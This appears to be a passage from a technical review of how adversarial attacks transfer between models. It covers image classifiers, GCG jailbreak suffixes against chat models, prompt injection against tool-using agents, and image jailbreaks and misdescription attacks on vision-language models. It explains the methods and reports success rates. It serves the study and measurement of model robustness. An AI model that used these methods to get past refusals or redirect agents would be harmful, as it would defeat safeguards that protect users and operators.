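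The larger budget also lets an attack change every pixel by up to 16 levels, about 6% of the full brightness range. Changes this large may make a picture harder for any classifier to recognize, much as blur or glare would, even if the surrogate and the target share no particular weakness. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers testing at this budget can mistake such damage for transfer.

With a budget of 16 levels, attack success depended heavily on the surrogate. Plain PGD attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of other designs on an average of only 6.2% of images, while those made on a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary networks on an average of 78.5%. Success also depended on the budget. OPS attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 71.9% of images at 16 levels but on 14.3% at 4.

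Targeted attacks provide another check, since general damage rarely produces a wrong label chosen in advance. When OPS had to produce a chosen label with a distortion of 16 levels, its transfer rate fell from 71.9% to 11.7%, and plain PGD's fell to zero. This fits the damage explanation but doesn't prove it, because targeted attacks also transferred poorly in early experiments with smaller distortions.

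Wang and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would be to add random noise of the same size to the same photographs, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. But the PGD images they made with the ordinary ResNet-50 had the same budget and fooled few other networks, so the pattern of the changes must matter as well as their size. Awad and colleagues examined which pixels most influenced their networks and found that a robust DenseNet121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. Changes aimed at the head and legs could fool many networks because the networks all use those features, or because the changes make the ostrich harder to see. These two explanations are difficult to separate with a budget of 16 levels.

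Normalised transfer success doesn't remove this problem. For Swin-B and ViT-B, it rose from 32% at 4 levels to 57% at 16, where transfer succeeded on 54.6% of images and direct PGD on 95.2%. As the budget grows, both success rates approach 100%, so their ratio does too, regardless of what the networks have in common.

A misclassified image counts towards a lower bound on vulnerability, even if the attack visibly damaged it, as long as a person would still give it its original label. Awad and colleagues' transfer results at 16 levels are therefore valid bounds, but weak ones for such a large budget. Transfer from robust surrogates at 16 levels left the robust targets with 13.2% accuracy on average, while direct PGD at only 5 levels left the same networks with about 10%, though on a larger set of images. Awad and colleagues report no direct attack at 16 levels, so nobody can calculate a normalised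 figure for their main result.

### Hiding whether a model has a defence

Attackers do better when their surrogate matches the target, so an operator might gain by hiding whether a model has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues studied this as a game in which the attacker chooses an undefended or a defended surrogate and the operator chooses an undefended or a defended target. The attacker tries to maximise the target's error rate, which the operator tries to minimise. The table gives the error rates for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet.

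| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the operator always deploys a defended model, the attacker will use a defended surrogate and cause 36.41% errors. The operator can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of deploying the undefended model. The best q makes the attacker's two choices equally good:

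58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%. An operator who has to reveal which model is running can't use this strategy and has an error rate of 36.41%. Fenaux and colleagues attribute the 0.34-percentage-point increase to transparency.

Fenaux and colleagues found that transparency reduced security in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. They take this as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security, but the effect is very small and depends on what the operator reveals. In a zero-sum game like this, an operator loses nothing by publishing the probability of using each model, as long as it doesn't reveal which model it draws each time, because the attacker still can't tell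 which one they are facing.

The calculation also considers only transfer attacks. In Wang and colleagues' test, direct PGD with a budget of 4 levels fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on every image. An operator who deployed such a network a fifth of the time would gain about a third of a point against transfer attackers, but attackers with full access could almost always fool that network.

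## Adversarial suffixes moved from open to closed language models

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can't see the weights of these closed models, but they can download open chatbots and search for text that makes them comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that such text sometimes works on closed models as well. The success rate ranged from about 2% on one closed model to 87% on another. Researchers have since disagreed about how reliably the method works.

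### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a request that the model should refuse. The suffix is a short string of text that usually makes little sense to a person. GCG searches for one that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to comply. For a request r and a suffix s, the loss on model m is

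Lₘ(r, s) = −log pₘ(agreeing opening | r followed by s)

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't shift a suffix by a tiny amount in the way PGD shifts a pixel. GCG swaps tokens instead. It uses the surrogate's gradients to shortlist swaps that look likely to lower the loss, measures the actual loss for a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. To find one suffix that works for many requests on several models, the attacker minimises the sum of the losses:

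min over s of Σₘ Σᵣ Lₘ(r, s)

The permitted inputs are the original request followed by any suffix of a given length, which was 20 tokens in most of these experiments. This length limit takes the place of ε.

GCG worked well as a direct attack on two open models. A single suffix built on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests for the chatbot Vicuna-7B and on 84% for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

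### Transfer to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on those two plus a pair of Guanaco models, another family of open chatbots. They also joined the three into one longer suffix, then tried the suffixes on 388 requests not used in the search. The table gives the share of requests that each closed model complied with.

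| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| The three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| At least one of the four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

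An attacker who must choose one suffix in advance can expect roughly the average success rate across suffixes. For the three suffixes listed, that average is 54% on GPT-3.5, 29% on GPT-4 and 1% on Claude 2. These averages are somewhat high because the Vicuna row leaves out the weaker of its two suffixes. The last row is higher because it counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, which can take four tries.

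As with combined attacks on images, the last row gives the best lower bound on white-box vulnerability. But GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests even without a suffix. Of the requests it had refused, 42% or more succeeded with at least one suffix.

The choice of surrogates could greatly affect how well a suffix transfers. On an older Claude model, the better of the two Vicuna suffixes worked on 2.6% of requests, while the suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 37.6%. With so few suffixes, luck may account for some of that difference.

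Transfer rates rose during the first half of a 500-step search and then began to fall, while the loss on the surrogates levelled off. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern for suffixes moved from one request to another. Those that ended the search with a high loss worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss.

### A later direct attack on Claude 2

The 2.1% for Claude 2 corresponds to 8 of the 388 requests. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reported a direct attack on Claude 2.0 that succeeded on all 50 requests in its test. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap this large. If both sets of requests were random samples, the 95% intervals would be about 1% to 4% for the transfer attack and 93% to 100% for the direct one.

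The two tests also used different selections from the same collection of requests, and the direct attack could do more than add a suffix. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface, which the API lacked, had blocked some of their attempts. The gap of about 98 points therefore does not measure how many working suffixes the transfer attack missed, but it does show that a transfer rate near zero was no evidence that Claude 2 could withstand a determined attacker.

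Zou and colleagues found that a little human effort could make up for failed transfer to GPT-3.5. One of them spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed, and GPT-3.5 then complied with nearly all of these requests.

### Vicuna and ChatGPT

Newer models appeared more robust, since GPT-4 complied less often than GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 hardly ever did. Zou and colleagues warned that this could be misleading. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses, which made it in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. In research on images, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. If this explains the results, the rate for GPT-3.5 was high partly because the surrogate closely matched it, and using a surrogate distilled from Claude might have produced a higher rate on Claude 2.

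They proposed testing this by distilling similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. A chart in their paper shows that suffixes built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred best overall, but it averages results over several closed models, so it doesn't show whether those suffixes worked especially well on Claude.

A newer result fits the explanation. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved search method. A suffix it built using only Vicuna-7B had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. The test requests included the 25 used to build the suffix, which may have raised the figures slightly. The experiments also can't show whether the suffix worked better on GPT-3.5 because of that model's link to Vicuna or because it was easier to attack in general.

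### The replication by Meade and colleagues

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment with 13 open models as targets. They built three suffixes on each of the surrogate groups that had worked best for Zou and colleagues, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the same requests without it.

The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the target for safety. The suffixes sometimes transferred to models that had only learned to imitate examples of good responses. They did not transfer reliably to Llama 2, Gemma or Starling, the three families that had gone through preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the responses that people or another model rated higher. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling, the average increase was zero. The test was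 easy for the attacker because it used the same 25 requests that were used to build the suffixes.

Building suffixes on preference-optimised models didn't solve the problem. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in either direction.

However, GCG was also a poor direct attack on these models. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B raised the attack's success rate on that model by only 4.0 points on average, and two of the three suffixes failed on every request. There is little reason to expect a suffix that fails on its surrogate to work on another model. Meade and colleagues concluded that preference-optimised models are extremely hard to jailbreak, but *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, which they cite, reports 100% success against the same model. That attack wasn't limited to GCG suffixes,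 so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that the low rates reflected GCG's limits much more than the model's strength.

In their replication, Meade and colleagues also ran a small test of the distillation explanation by training a copy of Llama 2 on responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy refused harmful requests almost as consistently as the original, but GCG defeated it quickly. They then tried suffixes from 21 surrogates and groups of surrogates, including this copy, on the original, and even the best had almost no effect. Distillation from the target was therefore not enough to make a good surrogate here, although transfer is hard to achieve against a target that resists GCG directly.

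### What the disagreement is about

Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the original results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They say that their findings don't contradict the earlier measurements and that transferable suffixes may exist for the models where theirs failed. They object to the claim of reliable, universal transfer. They call a search unreliable if most runs fail to produce a good suffix, and they call transfer inconsistent if a suffix fails on most other models.

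Both teams can be right, because one working suffix is enough to establish a lower bound. If nine searches fail and the tenth finds a suffix that succeeds on 40% of requests, the target's vulnerability is at least 40%, even though the average over the ten searches is 4%. The average matters more to an attacker who can run only one search, or to a tester who wants to know how likely the method is to reveal a weakness.

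Later evidence on how well suffixes transfer is mixed. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports that suffixes from a modified search on Vicuna-7B transferred at least as well as the original ones. It used the same 388 requests and a set of models chosen to match the earlier protocol. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports difficulty finding any suffix, among 100 generated, that worked across both requests and models. It therefore studies one suffix on one small model.

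Differences in scoring make the figures harder to compare. According to Meade and colleagues, the original team counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Meade and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, a suffix built on Gemma-2-2B had a success rate of 95.5% under a phrase-based test but 45.5% under a stricter judge. If the stricter judge is right, about half of the apparent successes avoided refusal phrases without complying, and the phrase-based figure is not a valid lower bound.

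### Transfer within a family

Models in one family usually share a developer and much of their training, yet a suffix transferred poorly between Gemma models, as one did between the two Llama 2 models. The suffix that the stricter judge scored at 45.5% on Gemma-2-2B scored 9.1% on Gemma-1.1-2B, a similarly small model, and 0% on the larger Gemma-2-9B. That test used only 22 requests, so the true rate on Gemma-2-9B could be as high as 15%.

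Attacks may fail to transfer even between models with the same architecture. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes built on three base models worked on those models but became ineffective after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. A robust ResNet-50 was similarly hard to attack using an ordinary one.

### Prompt injection

Transfer within a family worked better in a recent test of prompt injection. Prompt injection targets agents, language models that can use tools such as an email account. The attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and hopes the agent will follow it instead of the user's request.

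Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG to this setting. They optimised a prefix and a suffix around the attacker's instruction, which stayed fixed. They tested the attack in AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, banks, travel services and workplace chats. A program checks whether the agent has carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email, so the figures don't depend on a judge's opinion of the response.

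A single-task attack is text optimised for one known combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal. A universal attack uses the same optimised text for many combinations. Hofer and colleagues built both kinds on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

| Target | Single-task attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
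| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The universal attack was weaker than the single-task attack on the surrogate but transferred better to every model for which the table gives exact figures. On Qwen3-32B, it kept about three-quarters of its surrogate success rate, while the single-task attack kept two-fifths. The universal attack had to work across many tasks, which may have kept it from overfitting to one situation on Qwen3-4B.

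These rates come from 20 combinations of tasks that Hofer and colleagues chose because the attack had worked on the surrogate, Qwen3-4B, at least some of the time. Over all 80 combinations in the study, the single-task attack succeeded on the surrogate only 23.0% of the time and the universal attack 24.1%. The selection makes sense for a study of transfer, since there is little to transfer when an attack fails on its surrogate. But it means that 24.7% is not an estimate of how often the attack would succeed on Qwen3-32B in general. If the attack failed on all of the other 60 combinations, its success rate over the full set would be about 6%, which is the lower bound the test supports.

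Hofer and colleagues conclude that these attacks are largely specific to a model family. Size alone can't explain the results, because the attacks kept much of their strength on much larger Qwen models. However, every target outside the Qwen family was a closed commercial model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a different family from that of the safety training and filters that commercial developers add. Testing an open model from another family, with about the same vulnerability as Qwen3-32B, would have helped separate them. Hofer and colleagues used only one surrogate and note that building the attack on several at once might improve transfer.

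### What the low rates say about closed models

The same study also tested Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) directly on GPT-5. TAP uses another language model to write candidate injections, tries them on the target, and develops the most promising ones further. It needs only the target's responses. Over all 80 combinations, the transferred GCG attacks succeeded against GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. TAP succeeded 4.5% of the time when it wrote an injection for each combination and 4.7% with universal injections.

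The direct attack therefore raised the lower bound on GPT-5's vulnerability at least fourfold, but the bound remained low. TAP with universal injections succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, so the transfer result correctly suggested that GPT-5 is harder to attack this way. However, the transfer result was a poor guide to how many tasks were at risk. TAP succeeded on about 14% of combinations with single-task injections and 30.0% with universal ones, counting a combination as a success if at least one injection from four separate searches worked.

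The 30.0% almost certainly counts a combination as a success if any of up to 24 runs succeeded. Four tries that each succeed 4.7% of the time can succeed on at most 18.8% of combinations on average, and Hofer and colleagues ran every injection six times. The 30.0% is therefore not a lower bound for an attacker with a single try.

TAP's result also depended on which model wrote the injections. When the researchers used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write them, the success rate of universal injections on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. A tester with only the weaker model to write injections would have found a direct success rate about as low as the transfer rate, and might have taken the similar rates as confirmation that GPT-5 was safe.

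GCG was a fairly weak attack even with full access to the model. On Qwen3-4B it succeeded about half as often as TAP, and choosing token swaps at random worked about as well as using gradients to choose them. Part of the low transfer rate may therefore come from the attack itself. The kinds of injection that succeeded also differed between GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 largely ignored text that tried to overrule the user, but sometimes followed text that looked like a normal part of the task. Hofer and colleagues cite a similar result from a public competition, where 95 attacks that had succeeded on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

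The study includes no direct attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it can't show whether these models resist most injections or Qwen3-4B is a bad surrogate for them. It also can't show which of the two models is more resistant.

### A surrogate with a similar defence

Transfer can work much better when the surrogate's defence is similar to the target's. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested this on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. The surrogate was an earlier model from the same Llama 3 line with an earlier version of the same defence. The attack, Checkpoint-GCG, also used checkpoints, copies of the surrogate saved during fine-tuning.

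The resulting suffix succeeded on the target 63.9% of the time. A suffix from standard GCG succeeded 0% of the time, even after 5,000 further search steps on the target's own weights. A tester who relied on standard GCG would have seen both the transfer attack and the direct attack fail on a model whose true vulnerability was at least 63.9%. As with the one-step-trained Inception v3, a better transfer attack showed that the direct attack wasn't working. After only five search steps on the target, the Checkpoint-GCG suffix succeeded on 78.3% of new examples.

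### Predicting which suffixes transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that distinguish the suffixes that transfer. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Most of their analysis covers transfer between requests on the same model, and a smaller part covers transfer between models.

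They relied on an earlier finding about how language models represent refusal. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Averaging these over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones gives a refusal direction v. Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves the activations away from refusal:

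suffix push = ⟨a(request), v⟩ − ⟨a(request + suffix), v⟩

where a is the vector of activations and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. They also measured how close the request was to the refusal direction without a suffix, and how far the suffix moved the activations in other directions.

The push was the strongest predictor on three of the four models. On the fourth, Vicuna, the request's own closeness to the refusal direction mattered more. With the other factors at their average values, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by between 21 and 37 on the other models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

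Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen 2.5 better than Qwen suffixes transferred to Llama. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly safety-trained model. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, with odds about 3.8 times higher for each standard deviation increase in the push. Transfer from Qwen to Llama was so rare that Ball and colleagues couldn't identify any significant predictor.

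To test whether the push helps cause success, the researchers changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. At the best setting, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix, or from 1.4% to 2.1%. At stronger settings, successes fell below 552. The push therefore seems to have some causal effect, at least on transfer between requests on one model, but the experiment did not test transfer to other models. Testers also need a model's activations to calculate the push, so they can't use it to predict whether a suffix will work on a closed model.

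## Adversarial images moved between vision-language models

Many chatbots now accept images, which lets attackers use PGD and similar methods on them. In the largest test, images that jailbreak one chatbot almost never worked on others. Researchers had expected them to, because attacks on image classifiers often transfer and text suffixes sometimes do. Images that make a model describe the wrong scene do transfer well, even to recent commercial models.

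### How a vision-language model reads a picture

A typical vision-language model has three parts:

1. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing what it shows. Many open models use CLIP, an encoder that learned to match pictures with captions.
2. A connector, also called a projector, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. It is often a small neural network.
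3. The language model reads the converted vectors together with the user's text and writes the answer.

For an image x and a text q, the answer is h(p(e(x)), q), where e is the encoder, p the connector and h the language model. An attacker with the weights can backpropagate from the answer through all three parts to the pixels. Two models may share an encoder and a language model but have different connectors.

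### Image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for single images that would make a model answer many different harmful requests. They minimised

L(image) = −Σₘ Σᵣ log pₘ(harmful answer to r | r, image)

where m runs over the surrogates and r over the requests. The image was 512 pixels square and could take any pixel values, so the attack had no perturbation budget. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for being both harmful and useful, which meant that nonsense did not count as a success.

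The researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every direct attack worked in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The same images had little or no effect on other models, including those with the same encoder or the same language model. The researchers then built images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on new requests, but no models outside it. Testing these models only with transferred images would have revealed almost none of their vulnerability to direct attack.

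Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible suffixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000, but nearly 10 to the power of 1,900,000 possible images of this size. The search can therefore find an image that works on all eight models but not on a ninth. If so, restricting the image should improve transfer more than adding surrogates.

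A later paper, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), supports this idea. Its method constrains the image pattern and rewards answers for having the right meaning rather than one exact wording, and the paper reports strong transfer between models. The earlier failures may therefore be largely due to the search method. Schaeffer and colleagues had explicitly left open the possibility that transferable image jailbreaks exist.

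Schaeffer and colleagues questioned an earlier report of transfer by Niu and co-authors, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success and didn't report how often the models gave such responses without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same target model one of the published example requests without an image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer, so the example doesn't show that the image had any effect.

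### How closely related the models had to be

Schaeffer and colleagues studied when transfer does occur by comparing models that started out with the same CLIP encoder, the same language model (Vicuna) and the same random initial weights in the connector. The target's training differed from the surrogate's in one detail. The optimised image reached a harmfulness score of about 87.5% on the surrogate itself.

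| How the target's training differed | Score without the attack | Score with the transferred image |
|---|---|---|
| One or two extra datasets | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes over the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Connector trained on its own first | not given | no transfer |

These scores are ratings of the answers, so they are not strictly attack success rates. Transfer faded gradually with further training. The image worked best on versions of the model saved after 1.25 and 1.5 passes and had lost most of its effect by three passes.

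The last row is surprising because the training change seems small. The surrogate's connector and language model were trained together from the start. The target's connector was first trained with the language model fixed, and then the two were trained together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to starting joint training with a different connector. They conclude that how image information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

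They then attacked several of these near-identical models at once, leaving out the target. Transfer improved with two surrogates and again with eight, when the score came close to the maximum. The target whose connector had first been trained on its own was again the exception, and resisted even the image built on all eight of the others. Attacking eight close relatives was therefore usually nearly as effective as attacking the target directly, although eight varied surrogates had been almost useless against an outside model. An attacker targeting a closed commercial model is unlikely to have eight close relatives of it.

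### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a more general explanation. They distinguish attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representation of that input. Their argument starts with a simple network

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the internal representation, a list of H numbers, and w is the set of weights that turns it into an output. A second network can hold the same information in different coordinates:

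φ₂(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w₂ = Qᵀw

where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input. An attacker who changes the input from x to x + δ therefore does the same damage to both.

Suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which generally differ. For example, suppose the representation has two numbers, w = (1, 0), and Q is a quarter turn. Adding (ε, 0) then raises the first network's output by ε but leaves the second's unchanged.

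If Q is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first. With H = 4,096, a common size for language models, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal layers worked on the surrogates but transferred much less. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that depth.

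For language models, they used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that the attacker inserts directly in front of the text and that need not correspond to real words. A soft prompt built on one language model rarely worked on an independently developed one, but it consistently transferred among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, most of them fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The average cosine similarity of the representations, where 1 means the same direction, was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 versions and below 0.05 for independent models. Centred kernel alignment, another common measure, was less useful because some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99.

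These experiments test the explanation and are not realistic attacks, because an outside attacker can't normally insert vectors into a target model. Gupta and colleagues apply the explanation to vision-language models by treating text as the real input. They argue that an image acts more like a change to the language model's internal state, because each model's connector translates images differently.

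Their experiments on 16 open vision-language models fit this account. Text suffixes built on two models succeeded on 0% to 100% of requests on the other 14, and tended to do better when the source and target shared a language model. No two of the models they compared represented the same pictures similarly after the connector. The attacks did transfer when the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. This agrees with the earlier finding that training the connector separately was enough to stop transfer.

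The explanation predicts that image jailbreaks will transfer between models whose connectors produce similar representations, and that text attacks will usually transfer more easily. Text attacks can still fail to transfer, as suffixes often did even between two sizes of Llama 2. Adversarial images change pixels, which all models receive in the same form, so by the proof's logic two models that responded identically to every image would be vulnerable to the same image jailbreaks. To account for the failed transfers, the explanation must also assume that real connectors make models respond differently to these unusual images, which the proof doesn't show.

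Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, that their soft prompts gave unstable results, and that similar representations may not be the only condition that allows transfer. They also tested only models with a separate connector. Rando and co-authors had found that image jailbreaks failed to transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text in one network from the start, so a connector can't be the only reason transfer fails.

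### Different encoders with the same connector

Wang and colleagues showed experimentally that the encoder alone can also block transfer. They changed only the encoder of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping the same connector and language model. One encoder was the ordinary CLIP, and the other three (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP) had the same architecture but were adversarially trained. The attacker tried to make the model give any wrong answer to a question about a picture. The test used 500 questions that every version answered correctly before the attack, and the attack had a budget of 4 levels out of 255.

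| Surrogate's encoder | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% (direct) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% (direct) | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% (direct) | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% (direct) |

Attacks built on ordinary CLIP almost never worked on the robust encoders FARE and SimCLIP, even though both are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Ordinary classifiers were similarly poor surrogates for robust ones.

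Attacks transferred better between robust encoders than between robust classifiers. Images built on FARE fooled the SimCLIP version 11.6% of the time, which is 91% of the direct rate. Across all pairs of robust encoders, transfer reached 43% to 91% of the direct rate, compared with at most about a third for PGD on the robust classifiers. FARE and SimCLIP were both adversarially fine-tuned without labels, which may be why they share more weaknesses with each other than with TeCoA. The attacker also had the target's exact connector and language model, so the figures don't measure how well an attack would work on a system with a different encoder, connector and language model.

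### Images that mislead commercial models

Attackers have had much more success in making closed models describe the wrong picture. They start with one photograph, such as a bird, and choose another, such as a boat. They then alter the first so that public encoders represent it like the second:

max over permitted δ of the average over surrogates i of cos( eᵢ(x + δ), eᵢ(t) )

Here x is the original photograph, t is the chosen photograph, and cos measures how similar the encoder's two outputs are. The attacker submits the altered photograph to a commercial model and asks the model to describe it.

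*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, a version that compares random crops of the two pictures, and claimed success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions from one step to the next, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over ten crops at each step and adds two pictures similar to the chosen one as further guides.

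They tested it on 100 pairs of photographs with a perturbation budget of 16 levels out of 255. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each description matched the chosen picture.

| Attack and surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, one CLIP encoder | 0% to 2% | 1% to 3% | 1% to 2% |
| M-Attack, several encoders | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIP encoders | 60% | 61% | 97% |
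| M-Attack-V2, the same four plus two other models | 73% | 75% | 99% |

The last row is the strongest result among these studies against recent commercial models. The 73% success rate on Astra is based on 100 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 81%. Results also seem to vary between runs, since another table in the same paper gives 68% instead of 60% for the version with four CLIP encoders. The near-zero rates for AttackVLM suggest that the judge seldom counted a failed attack as a success. General image damage is also unlikely to explain the successes, because the attack was targeted.

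But an attack could succeed by this measure without the description matching in every detail. Zhao and colleagues also checked the descriptions against keywords that people had written for the chosen pictures. All the keywords matched in only 29% of cases on Astra, 28% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 45% on Claude. The results also depended on the budget, and at 4 levels every transfer attack they tried was weak against the two OpenAI models.

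Low transfer rates on commercial models can again be misleading. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested an attack called VISTA, which covers parts of an image, records how a vision-language model's answers change, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that matter most. One version uses the answers of an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the target. The other queries the target 121 times per image, which makes it a hybrid attack. The perturbation budget was again 16 levels.

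| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| VISTA, no queries to the target | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, 121 queries per image | 97% | 85% | 70% |

VISTA fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 64% of pairs without querying it, although the model seems to resist these images when judged by M-Attack alone. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, M-Attack worked far better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on GPT-6 Astra, reversing the order of the two companies' models. The studies used different models, surrogates and judges, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

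These attacks may transfer because encoders trained on similar pictures represent what a picture shows in largely the same way. If several public encoders represent an altered picture of a bird as a boat, a commercial model's encoder may do so too, and the connector then passes on that representation as it would for any other picture. An image jailbreak probably needs vectors that no ordinary picture produces, and their effect depends more on the particular connector. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

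Some evidence suggests that the success of these attacks depends on the encoder. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes images meant to make AI agents ignore a price limit. In a preliminary test, the images succeeded on 82% of attempts against a standard CLIP encoder, 52% against a variant called EVA-CLIP, and 39% to 45% against two encoders outside the CLIP family. The paper presents these rounded figures as indicative only.

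### Misdescribing a picture and dropping a refusal

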